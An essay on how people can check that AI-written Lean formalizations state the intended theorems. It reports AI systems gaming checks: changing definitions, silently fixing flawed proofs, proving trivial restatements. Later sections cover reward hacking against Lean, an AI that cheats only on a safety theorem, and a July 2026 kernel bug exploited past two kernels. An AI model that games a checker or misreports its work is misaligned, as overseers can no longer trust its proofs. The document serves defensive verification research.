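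The final theorem has 12 hypotheses, but that count can be misleading. At one stage the project had bundled 15 hypotheses into a single structure, which shortened the list without removing any assumptions. The project removed them with about 4,000 lines of estimates, which show that the bundled conditions hold for the electrical force between particles. Some of these estimates show that certain integrals converge near the point where two particles have the same velocity, where the formula for collisions becomes infinite. Mathlib gives a divergent integral the value 0, so if these integrals had diverged, Lean's version of the collisions would have been wrong.

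Ilin and three AI systems spent ten days on the theorem, including a review in which Claude was told to act as a hostile referee, but the theorem still contained a mistake. It assumed that the particle density was `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`. Ilin had meant *smooth*, which requires derivatives of every order, but in Mathlib ⊤ here means *analytic*, a much stronger condition under which a function's values in one small region determine its values everywhere. The Lean theorem therefore left out most of the cases he wanted. Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, noticed the mistake as soon as Ilin announced the result. He had checked only that line, and he wondered how many other mistakes there were. The corrected theorem was stronger than planned, because the proof turned out to need only three derivatives in velocity and two in space.

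A smaller mismatch remains between the Lean and English statements in Ilin's paper. The English version limits how fast the logarithm of the density can grow, while the Lean version limits how steep it can be, which is a stronger condition. A density whose logarithm has ever finer ripples can satisfy the English condition and violate the Lean one. Read literally, the English theorem therefore covers more cases than Lean has checked, although Ilin describes the steepness condition a few lines later.

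False statements caused less trouble. The project submitted 220 lemmas to Aristotle, which proved 111 and disproved 28. Some of the 28 lacked a technical hypothesis, and others gave estimates that fail for the electrical force. The kernel would have rejected any proof of these lemmas anyway, but the counterexamples saved time.

Expert reviewers also suggested proving that the 12 hypotheses can all hold at once. The AI did so with an example, the bell-shaped distribution with no electric or magnetic field. This shows that the hypotheses don't contradict each other, but it could not have exposed an extra hypothesis that assumed the answer. If the theorem had assumed that the velocities follow a bell curve, the same example would still have satisfied every hypothesis. Ilin accepts that other definitions, including the one for collisions, could still contain undetected mistakes.

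### Lean code that proves something else

In larger collections, the theorem stated in Lean is sometimes not the paper's main theorem. About 290 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Buzzard writes on Xena that in around 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of them is a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the conjecture in full, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result that is weaker than the conjecture.

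OpenAI had never said that the Lean code it published alongside the papers proved the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished when the release date came. The 13% figure shows how much a reader could get wrong by assuming that "comes with Lean code" means "proved in Lean", not how often AI mistranslates. It also doesn't show how many of the other 250 or so statements are faithful. Buzzard has no reason to expect them to fail, but nobody had yet checked the statements for many of the papers.

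Some statements are too long to check quickly. Axiom Math's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, also from October, relies on an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from this library, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. These definitions cover all the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern, most of which Mathlib still lacks. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

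That evidence rules out some errors better than others. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But the theorem would still be true, and perhaps easier to prove, if the faulty definition had added extra groups.

A project at Meta shows how badly large-scale translation can go. In spring 2026 its researchers announced that AI had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library of about 45,000 checked declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the library. One looked at a book in which AI had supposedly formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that the system's successes in algebraic geometry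 were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had tested the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. Those tests failed to catch the bad translations, so a low reported error rate would not have been reassuring. Models have improved since then.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues are mainly concerned with a mismatch between a paper's proof and the proof checked in Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. It published a long paper and a Lean repository that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but they deny that it shows that the paper's proof is correct, because several intermediate results differ between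 the two.

One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns undoing a certain kind of derivative. According to the paper, controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input is enough to control m derivatives of the output. The nearest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs break a function into waves and require the sum over all frequencies to converge. In the paper, the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a general lemma in which they shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative of the input.

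Another example is a bound on the effect of pressure, used in the proof that two solutions must coincide. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof avoids a theorem the paper cites. Neither bound obviously implies the other.

Such differences are likely whenever an AI writes a Lean proof from a written one. It revises the code until Lean accepts a proof of the right theorem, and that test doesn't reward it for following the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without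 mentioning the change, and returned Lean code that compiles, so a user could wrongly take the result as confirmation of the original proof.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is right, and they want it to go through ordinary peer review. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up can ignore the dispute. It matters to anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, or to learn from the paper why the blow-up happens. The same would apply in alignment theory, where researchers may care more about a lemma than about the theorem it was for. Each result someone takes from a paper needs its own comparison with the Lean code. AI can help with this. When asked to look for the two mismatches, GPT-6 Astra described each in a little over three minutes, although confirming them by hand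 was slow.

Mathematicians also object to the Navier–Stokes result for a reason unrelated to Lean. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem, written in 2000, allows a proof in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without an outside force. A Lean statement of the prize problem could therefore match the official text exactly, and a proof of it could still leave the experts' question open.

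### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of automatic translation, and conclude that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

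In one example, a textbook defines a number n as the smallest one for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark makes sense only if n exists. Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. Whatever n is, x = n and y = 0 is a solution, so no n qualifies and r does not exist. An AI can still write n in Lean as `sInf` of the set of qualifying numbers, which normally means the smallest member. Mathlib sets `sInf` of an empty set of natural numbers to 0, so n becomes 0 and r becomes 1. Lean then accepts the identity even though the book's r does not exist.

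A faithful translator would have to notice that no suitable n exists. For any one value of n, a program can search for solutions to the equation, and n qualifies if the search would go on forever. Deciding whether it would is a case of the halting problem. A device that solved the halting problem would settle only one value at a time, so one might have to use it for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method always works either. Mathematicians showed decades ago how to encode any program's run as a polynomial equation with nine unknowns, so deciding whether a suitable n exists is as hard as deciding whether a program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can do that in general, even with the device. Bastounis and colleagues also construct problems that are harder by any number of levels, by adding further layers of "for every" and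 "there is" to the definition.

The theorem is about a translator that must give the right answer for every definition of this form, so it doesn't make any particular definition hard to check. Checking the equation x + y − n = 0 takes one line, and programmers often prove that a particular program stops, although no method can decide this for all programs.

A translator can also avoid the problem by declining to answer. Mathematicians who write "the smallest n such that…" are supposed to show that one exists, and a translator can ask for that proof. Mathlib's `Nat.find` function returns the smallest number with a given property only if the user supplies this proof. An AI that used `Nat.find` instead of `sInf` would get stuck on the faulty textbook, and its user would learn that the proof was missing.

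In a short statement, a reader can find each expression that might have no value and check whether it has one. The natural latents theorem has few such expressions because its variables take finitely many values and its sums are finite. The 5,600 lines of definitions behind the finite simple groups are difficult to check because someone has to read them all and know the groups well enough to spot a mistake.

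## How can people check that a statement is the right one?

The most direct way to avoid a mistranslation is for a person to write the formal statement and leave only the proof to AI. A proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, would apply this to the mathematics of AI safety, including work by Wentworth and Kosoy and older theories such as logical induction. The applicant, a mathematician with some experience of Lean, would publish five things for each result:

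1. A compressed article, written by hand in ordinary mathematical language, with only the definitions and the theorem or conjecture.
2. Notes on any differences from the original source.
3. A target file, which states the same things in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A person writes this too, and adds test lemmas that should hold if the definitions are right.
4. A solution file, in which AI supplies most of the proofs.
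5. A configuration file for Comparator, the tool that checks that the solution proves what the target states.

The applicant had seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The budget ranged from $7,000 for two months to $30,000 for six months. Nobody had bid by late July 2026, and there has been no known funding or output since then.

### A target file for the natural latents conjecture

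The natural latents conjecture is a good subject for this protocol because it needs little beyond the definition of uncertainty. A target file for it could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib
noncomputable section

variable {Ω A B D : Type} [Fintype Ω] [Fintype A] [Fintype B] [Fintype D]
  [DecidableEq A] [DecidableEq B] [DecidableEq D]

-- H(f): uncertainty about f
def H (p : Ω → ℝ) (f : Ω → A) : ℝ :=
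  ∑ a : A, Real.negMulLog (∑ w : Ω, if f w = a then p w else 0)

-- H(f|g): uncertainty left about f once g is known
def condH (p : Ω → ℝ) (f : Ω → A) (g : Ω → B) : ℝ :=
  H p (fun w => (f w, g w)) - H p g

-- I(f;g|h): what g adds about f once h is known
def condI (p : Ω → ℝ) (f : Ω → A) (g : Ω → B) (h : Ω → D) : ℝ :=
  condH p f h - condH p f (fun w => (g w, h w))

theorem fair_bit : H (fun _ : Bool => (1 / 2 : ℝ)) id = Real.log 2 := sorry

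theorem known (p : Ω → ℝ) (f : Ω → A) : condH p f f = 0 := sorry

theorem unknown :
    condH (fun _ : Bool => (1 / 2 : ℝ)) id (fun _ => ()) = Real.log 2 := sorry

theorem natural_latent : ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ (k m n : ℕ)
    (p : Fin k × Fin m × Fin n → ℝ), (∀ w, 0 ≤ p w) → ∑ w, p w = 1 →
    ∃ g : Fin k × Fin m → Fin k × Fin m,
      let X := fun w : Fin k × Fin m × Fin n => w.1
      let Y := fun w : Fin k × Fin m × Fin n => w.2.1
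      let V := fun w : Fin k × Fin m × Fin n => w.2.2
      let G := fun w => g (X w, Y w)
      condI p X Y G + condH p G X + condH p G Y ≤
        C * (condI p X Y V + condI p V X Y + condI p V Y X) := sorry
```

Here `p` gives the probability of each outcome, and `Real.negMulLog x` is −x·log x. The last theorem is the conjecture for variables with finitely many values. The notes on differences would list Lean's use of the natural logarithm, which means the code doesn't measure uncertainty in bits. This change of units multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same factor and leaves C unchanged.

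The three short theorems in the middle are the test lemmas. The first is that a fair coin toss has uncertainty log 2, which is one bit. The other two are that nobody is uncertain about something they already know (`known`) and that someone who learns nothing about a fair toss stays fully uncertain (`unknown`).

Suppose the author had mistakenly subtracted `H p f` instead of `H p g` in `condH`. The lemma `known` would still hold, because f and g are the same there. But the left side of `unknown` would become 0, so that lemma would be false and no AI could prove it. A test catches a mistake only if the right and wrong definitions give different results on it. These three tests don't involve C, for example, so they wouldn't reveal a misplaced "there is a C" in the main theorem, and someone still has to read that line.

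### What Comparator guarantees

The configuration file for this example is short:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Target",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["natural_latent", "fair_bit", "known", "unknown"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results. It checks that every definition used in the listed statements is identical in the two files and that the proofs use only the permitted axioms. Then it runs the solution through Lean's kernel and, in this case, a second kernel called nanoda. If an AI had changed the definition of `condH` in its solution, Comparator would reject the file.

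Lean's reference manual calls Comparator the "gold standard" and recommends it for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces. The Manifund applicant's experience with Claude Code is a reason to use Comparator more widely, since an AI can change a definition without intending to deceive. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute argued for target files that import nothing outside Mathlib, so that people can see what a proof has to establish.

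Comparator can't detect a mistake in the target file, because it treats that file as correct. It also gives weaker guarantees when the target leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the solver must define the best possible constant in the natural latents theorem. It could define the constant as "the smallest C that works" and prove that this is the best one without finding a number. Comparator's documentation gives a similar example and requires a further check, possibly by a person, of any definition that a solver supplies. The Manifund protocol would allow definitions to be left open where other lemmas determine their meaning well enough.

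### Test lemmas that settle the meaning completely

Ordinary test lemmas can expose a bad definition but can't show that a definition is right. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) uses sets of lemmas, called shadows, that are together equivalent to the intended theorem. If the theorem is "A implies B₁ and B₂", its shadows could be "A implies B₁" and "A implies B₂". A new Lean statement passes if Lean can prove each shadow from the statement and can prove the statement from all the shadows together. A statement that left out B₂ would fail the first check, and one that added a conclusion B₃ would fail the second.

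A language model drafted the shadows, and preparing them took about ten minutes per problem. The checks agreed with experts on 98.8% of the AI-written formalizations that the experts judged. But proving that a set of shadows is complete requires already having a correct Lean version of the theorem. Shadows are therefore more useful for grading many attempts at a known problem than for a new conjecture that nobody has formalized.

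For a new result, people can look for counterexamples. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false target statements that survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept leaving a `sorry` and proposing larger and larger rewrites of the proof. A person found the errors by constructing cases in which the statements failed. The project recommends that people read every target before an AI tries to prove it, and reread it if a `sorry` remains after repeated attempts. Counterexamples help only when the error makes the statement false. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a definition is so loose that later lemmas become trivially provable and the proofs seem to be going well.

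### Two formalizations of the same theorem

Two people can also formalize a theorem separately and try to prove their versions equivalent. An extra hypothesis or a swapped argument in one version would probably block the proof. The researcher who derived his own natural latents statement from Lorell's theorem didn't have to prove the converse, because he trusted his own version.

When neither version is trusted, an equivalence proof can be worthless. In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, as *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) points out. Once Lean has a proof of each version, it can prove them equivalent without comparing them. People can avoid this by comparing definitions, for example by proving that the two versions of `condH` give the same number for every distribution.

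Automatic checkers instead limit the proof methods that can be used to show two statements are equivalent. BEq+ allows only simple computation and rewriting, so it usually cannot prove two theorems separately and call them equivalent. Min and colleagues report that 98.0% of the pairs BEq+ accepts are equivalent, but that it accepts only 48.3% of all equivalent pairs. It did much worse on ShadowBench, where only 40% of the AI-written formalizations it accepted were faithful. Han and colleagues explain that BEq+ compares the final theorems and ignores the definitions they rely on. This omission is serious for agent foundations, where the definitions are often the hard part.

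Two formalizers can also make the same mistake, especially when the written text is ambiguous. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, found that papers did not always make clear which of several standard meanings of a "solution" to a differential equation they used. The team had to ask some papers' authors what they meant.

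### Finding the definitions that matter

AI often writes the statements as well, and people only compare them with the paper. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) organizes a library of results from economics and computer science this way. The reader then needs to know which parts of the code could change the theorem's meaning.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a program that maps everything a theorem depends on. A feature called Lean Compass keeps whatever appears in a statement or a definition and removes whatever appears only in a theorem's proof, which the reader can skip because the kernel already checks it. The body of a definition has to stay because nobody can tell what `condH` means from its name and the types of its inputs.

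The savings depend on the project. Each item below is one declaration, such as a definition or a theorem:

| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items left to read |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| Construction of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
| A security lemma for digital signatures | 45 | 22 |
| Another result from the signature project | 9 | 8 |

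On average, Lean Compass removed 94 to 99% of the items in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27.3% in the signature project, which consists mostly of definitions. A new theory of agents would probably resemble the signature project. The tool guarantees that the theorem means what it should if Mathlib is correct and every remaining item means what it should, but a person has to judge each of those items. The tool counts them without measuring how long they take to read.

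That judgement can go out of date when someone edits a definition. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) connects Lean code to the paper it formalizes and lets a mathematician mark a result as "audited". Only a person can set this mark, and the software removes it as soon as anyone changes the annotation, the Lean code or any project file the code imports. In the paper's case study, one AI agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the result it was meant to prove, and the mathematician had to correct it.

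### Translation back into English

A reader who doesn't know Lean can ask an AI to translate a formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original English statement. This can expose a missing hypothesis or a wrong domain. The check works badly if the AI relies on the names of definitions instead of their contents. For example, it could easily describe `LooselyObedient`, the faulty definition from the last section, as "an agent that eventually switches off when told to". The translation therefore needs to spell out the definitions, which may make it as hard to read as the code.

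Translating Lean into English seems to be more reliable than translating English into Lean. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps in both directions. Experts judged the translations of 40 of 1,155 steps unfaithful. Only four of those involved a mistake in translating Lean into English, and most of the others arose in translating English into Lean. Translations were unfaithful for 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones, partly because the system corrected students' errors to make the code compile.

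Back-translation can't certify a statement, however, because a person or another AI has to compare two English texts. Min and colleagues include it among the methods that offer no guarantee.

### How often are AI-written statements faithful?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on translating 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every translation that compiled, and a translation counted as faithful if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. ShadowBench is harder because its 178 problems are at postgraduate or research level and systems must produce proofs as well as statements.

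| Test | System | Compiled | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook statements | GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Textbook statements | GPT-5.2 with Lean and search tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Textbook statements | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Textbook statements | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |
| ShadowBench | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 20.2% | 2.8% |
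| ShadowBench | The same, with the Numina Lean tools | 61.8% | 11.2% |

(Only GPT-5.2 graded the outputs of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.)

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of letting the model see Lean's error messages. For GPT-5.2 without other tools, this raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203. The number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. Repeated correction using error messages helps, but it also removes compile errors, which are the most visible sign that something is wrong.

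The newer models seem to be much better on textbook material. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the compiling outputs from GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed those 54 and found real translation errors in only four. That second review misses about one error in six, and Opus was partly reviewing its own outputs. The outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted had no second review, so the true error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

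The tools around a model still make a large difference on less familiar mathematics. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 771 theorems with proofs, mostly from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. They found no public Lean versions of these theorems. Claude Code alone produced a formalization with the right meaning for 41.9% of them. It reached 72.5% with the Numina tools and 79.8% with AIProver, a specialized agent that it can call. Even with AIProver, about one theorem in five had no faithful statement, although mathematicians agree on the definitions in these areas.

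### Can AI judge faithfulness?

In a random sample of 59 outputs from the prover Aristotle, the test that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. They judged about 80% of the sample faithful, so a test that accepted every output would have agreed with them about 80% of the time.

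ShadowBench was a harder test for AI judges. Han and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each judge every output three times, and took the majority of the nine votes. The majority agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed about 82% of the time, because only about 18% of the outputs were faithful. The AI judges accepted only 9% of the faithful outputs, and most of the outputs they accepted were unfaithful. They may have done worse here than on the textbook statements largely because ShadowBench solutions usually include several definitions of their own, whereas the textbook statements rely on Mathlib.

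As translators improve, an AI judge's rejections become less informative. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a translator's statements are unfaithful, then 79% of the statements the judge rejects are actually unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that figure drops to 8%, and people who check the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms.

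An AI judge can also change its verdict when shown evidence it could have found itself. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) looked at problems that have exactly one correct answer. If Lean can prove a statement with two different answers filled in, the statement must be unfaithful. In 225 such cases, two AI judges both called the statement unfaithful 187 times and both called it faithful 17 times. When told that Lean had proved the statement with two different answers, they reversed all 17 verdicts.

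AI may be more useful as an auditor that looks for specific mistakes. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement. The team then ran three rounds of AI audits, instructing the AI to look for subtle errors and test special cases. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements and missing assumptions in seven of the papers. People confirmed and fixed the problems, and nobody has found another mistake since the statements became public. An audit that finds no mistakes still proves little, but anyone who can read the code can check a counterexample that an audit reports.

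### How well do people spot errors?

The 11 mistakes are a reason for caution about handwritten statements too. According to Min and colleagues, researchers have corrected 118 of the 371 handwritten statements in ProofNet, an earlier set of undergraduate problems, and at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench, an earlier set of competition problems. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026.

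Reviewers also disagree. In the sample of 59, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. According to one statement from the same project, a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity, and the Lean statement is false. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and Gemini gave it 10.

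Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, asked seven people to formalize six problems each, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of getting both statement and proof right by about 30 percentage points. The participant who relied most on AI had little experience with Lean and got only one problem right. The study is small and predates today's agents. It also measures how well people write formalizations, which may differ from how well they notice mistakes in someone else's. The Manifund applicant suggested planting errors to test how well people find them, but no such test appears to have been published.

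### The length of a statement

All these methods become harder to use as definitions get longer. The classification of finite simple groups takes about five lines to state in Lean, but those lines depend on the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that Xena describes. The statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines.

If a careful reader had a 1% chance of overlooking an error in each 100 lines, the chance of overlooking at least one would be about 0.3% for the 30-line natural latents file, 43% for the finite simple groups and 63% for the Hodge conjecture. The 1% is assumed for illustration, but the risk grows with length whatever the rate is. An error in one definition can also affect every later definition that builds on it.

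Mathlib reduces this work in established mathematics, but it has large gaps. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers for how hard their main theorems would be to state, and found that Mathlib already had every definition needed for only 40 of them. For 30 others, supplying the definitions would be a major research project. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, lean-eval, mostly accepts problems that need no more than about a page of setup beyond Mathlib.

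Some statements in agent foundations are well within that limit, including the natural latents conjecture and Mayer's theorem about Kosoy's zipline programs.

Theories about agents that reason about proofs or programs, such as the five-and-ten problem and logical induction, would probably take hundreds or thousands of lines of code to state in full. But much of that code would describe standard logic, which people could check once and reuse.

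For corrigibility, the main difficulty may be finding the right definition rather than checking a long one. The two-line definition of `Obedient` in the last section is easy to read and to test, but an agent that waits a million years before switching off satisfies it. The Manifund applicant says that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system to put in a target file.

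## What if the AI is trying to get a false result accepted?

An AI can make mistakes in a proof for the same reasons a person can. A check that catches those mistakes may not be good enough if the AI gains something whenever the check accepts its proof.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. It calls a proof honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the code has bugs, and malicious if the code is written to mislead the user or exploit a flaw in the system. It counts any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. If alignment researchers read only the theorem statements, all their AI-written proofs will count as malicious, whatever the AI's intentions.

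### Pressure from training

Lean is attractive for training AI because it checks proofs automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the check has a flaw, an attempt that exploits it earns the same reward as a real proof. Learning to exploit such flaws is called reward hacking. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which uses Lean's compiler as the source of reward in a search for proofs, argues for also auditing proofs at the kernel level.

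The pressure to exploit flaws in the checker is greatest when the statement to be proved is false. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a flaw, and a model makes ten million attempts at each problem. If the statement is true, the ten or so bad proofs may be outnumbered by thousands of valid ones. But a false statement has no valid proof, so every proof that earns a reward is a bad one. New theory contains many false statements, such as the lemmas that Aristotle disproved in Ilin's plasma project.

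All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. But an AI with aims of its own would care which false result people believed. It could prove thousands of ordinary lemmas properly and cheat only on the theorem that a certain way of training AI is safe, so its good record on the lemmas would be little reassurance.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, warns in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut", and calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety. There was already an example in 2025, a "very subtle" case involving the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which Rute (2025) cites in *A better Lean checker* as evidence that people can trick Lean. Rute also warned that the official tools of the time could approve a theorem whose displayed statement was misleading.

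### What people have to trust

A false result can get through only if something that people trust is wrong:

| What people trust | Main defence | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic | Translations between it and set theory | Set theory with some very large infinite sets is consistent |
| The kernel | Several independently written kernels | No single proof can exploit bugs in all of them |
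| The software around the kernel | Building the proof in a sandbox and checking an exported copy outside it | The sandbox and the checking tool work |
| The axioms | A list of permitted axioms | The three standard axioms are acceptable |
| The statement and its definitions | A file that people have written or read | The file says what they meant |

Comparator combines the last four defences. It dates from June 2026, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for dealing with "unaligned AI", together with an option that runs several kernels.

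The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file runs it as a program. Buzzard writes on Xena that he put Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox before compiling it, since AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. The exported copy contains only data, so it cannot run anything on the machine that checks it.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on trusting a successor's proofs, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

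The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, from which Lean can derive any claim, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The kernel omitted a required check on one complicated kind of definition. No genuine theorem appears to have been affected. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug by accident, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error, and an author would have had to bypass that stage deliberately. Anyone who doubts an older proof can recheck it with the corrected kernel.

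More troubling, the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. Nanoda did not share the official kernel's bug, but that version had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed shortly before, and the proof exploited both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledged that Comparator alone did not protect against the kernel bug, and urged users to update nanoda as well.

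De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, because a false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people need current versions of both kernels. That is fair, though one person with an AI can evidently find two bugs. Lean had another kernel bug that month. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding it six days earlier, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect Comparator. A later release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), made the kernel stricter again. AI seems to be speeding up the discovery of such bugs, which makes Lean safer as long as whoever finds them reports them.

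### How independent are the kernels?

By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, had 36 entries in languages from Rust to COBOL, some of them variants of the same program. The official kernel and nanoda both reject all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, while several experimental entries accept some of them. A perfect score shows that a kernel handles the mistakes people already know about, but it is weaker evidence that the kernel would handle new ones.

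Extra kernels add little protection if they share code or ideas. The independent checker lean4lean also had the July bug, because its author had carried over that part of the official kernel's design. A stronger approach is to prove a kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) does this for parts of the kernel, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. The complicated definitions involved in the July bug are among the last areas left to cover.

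Other proof assistants have the same problem. Lawrence Paulson, who formalized Gödel's incompleteness theorems in Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that another could turn up tomorrow. He questions how much Lean puts in its kernel, since people have to trust everything in it.

### Can Lean withstand hostile input?

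*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives mathematicians a reason to think Lean's logic is consistent. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. Werner's paper also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with added inaccessible cardinals, the very large infinite sizes that Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore produce a contradiction in the enlarged set theory, which most mathematicians would find very surprising.

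This reassurance applies to a logic on paper, but the July bug was in a program. Some researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software, argue that proof assistants were never built to withstand hostile input. Lean lets users add their own notation and code for interpreting it, which helps mathematicians but also gives a dishonest author many places to hide something. Developers of these systems have traditionally treated a proof of `False` as a bug to fix in due course, because colleagues rarely try to cheat one another. At one count, Agda's developers had fixed 74 such bugs and nine were still open.

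The reply is that this reflects a lack of effort rather than a fundamental difficulty. Proof assistants are already much closer to withstanding attack than most software, and the part that needs hardening is small. Comparator and the new kernels support this reply, since most of them appeared within a year of people asking for them. But a security record of a few months is short, and the July proof got past a setup many people would have considered safe.

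### A bet on whether an AI will fool the experts

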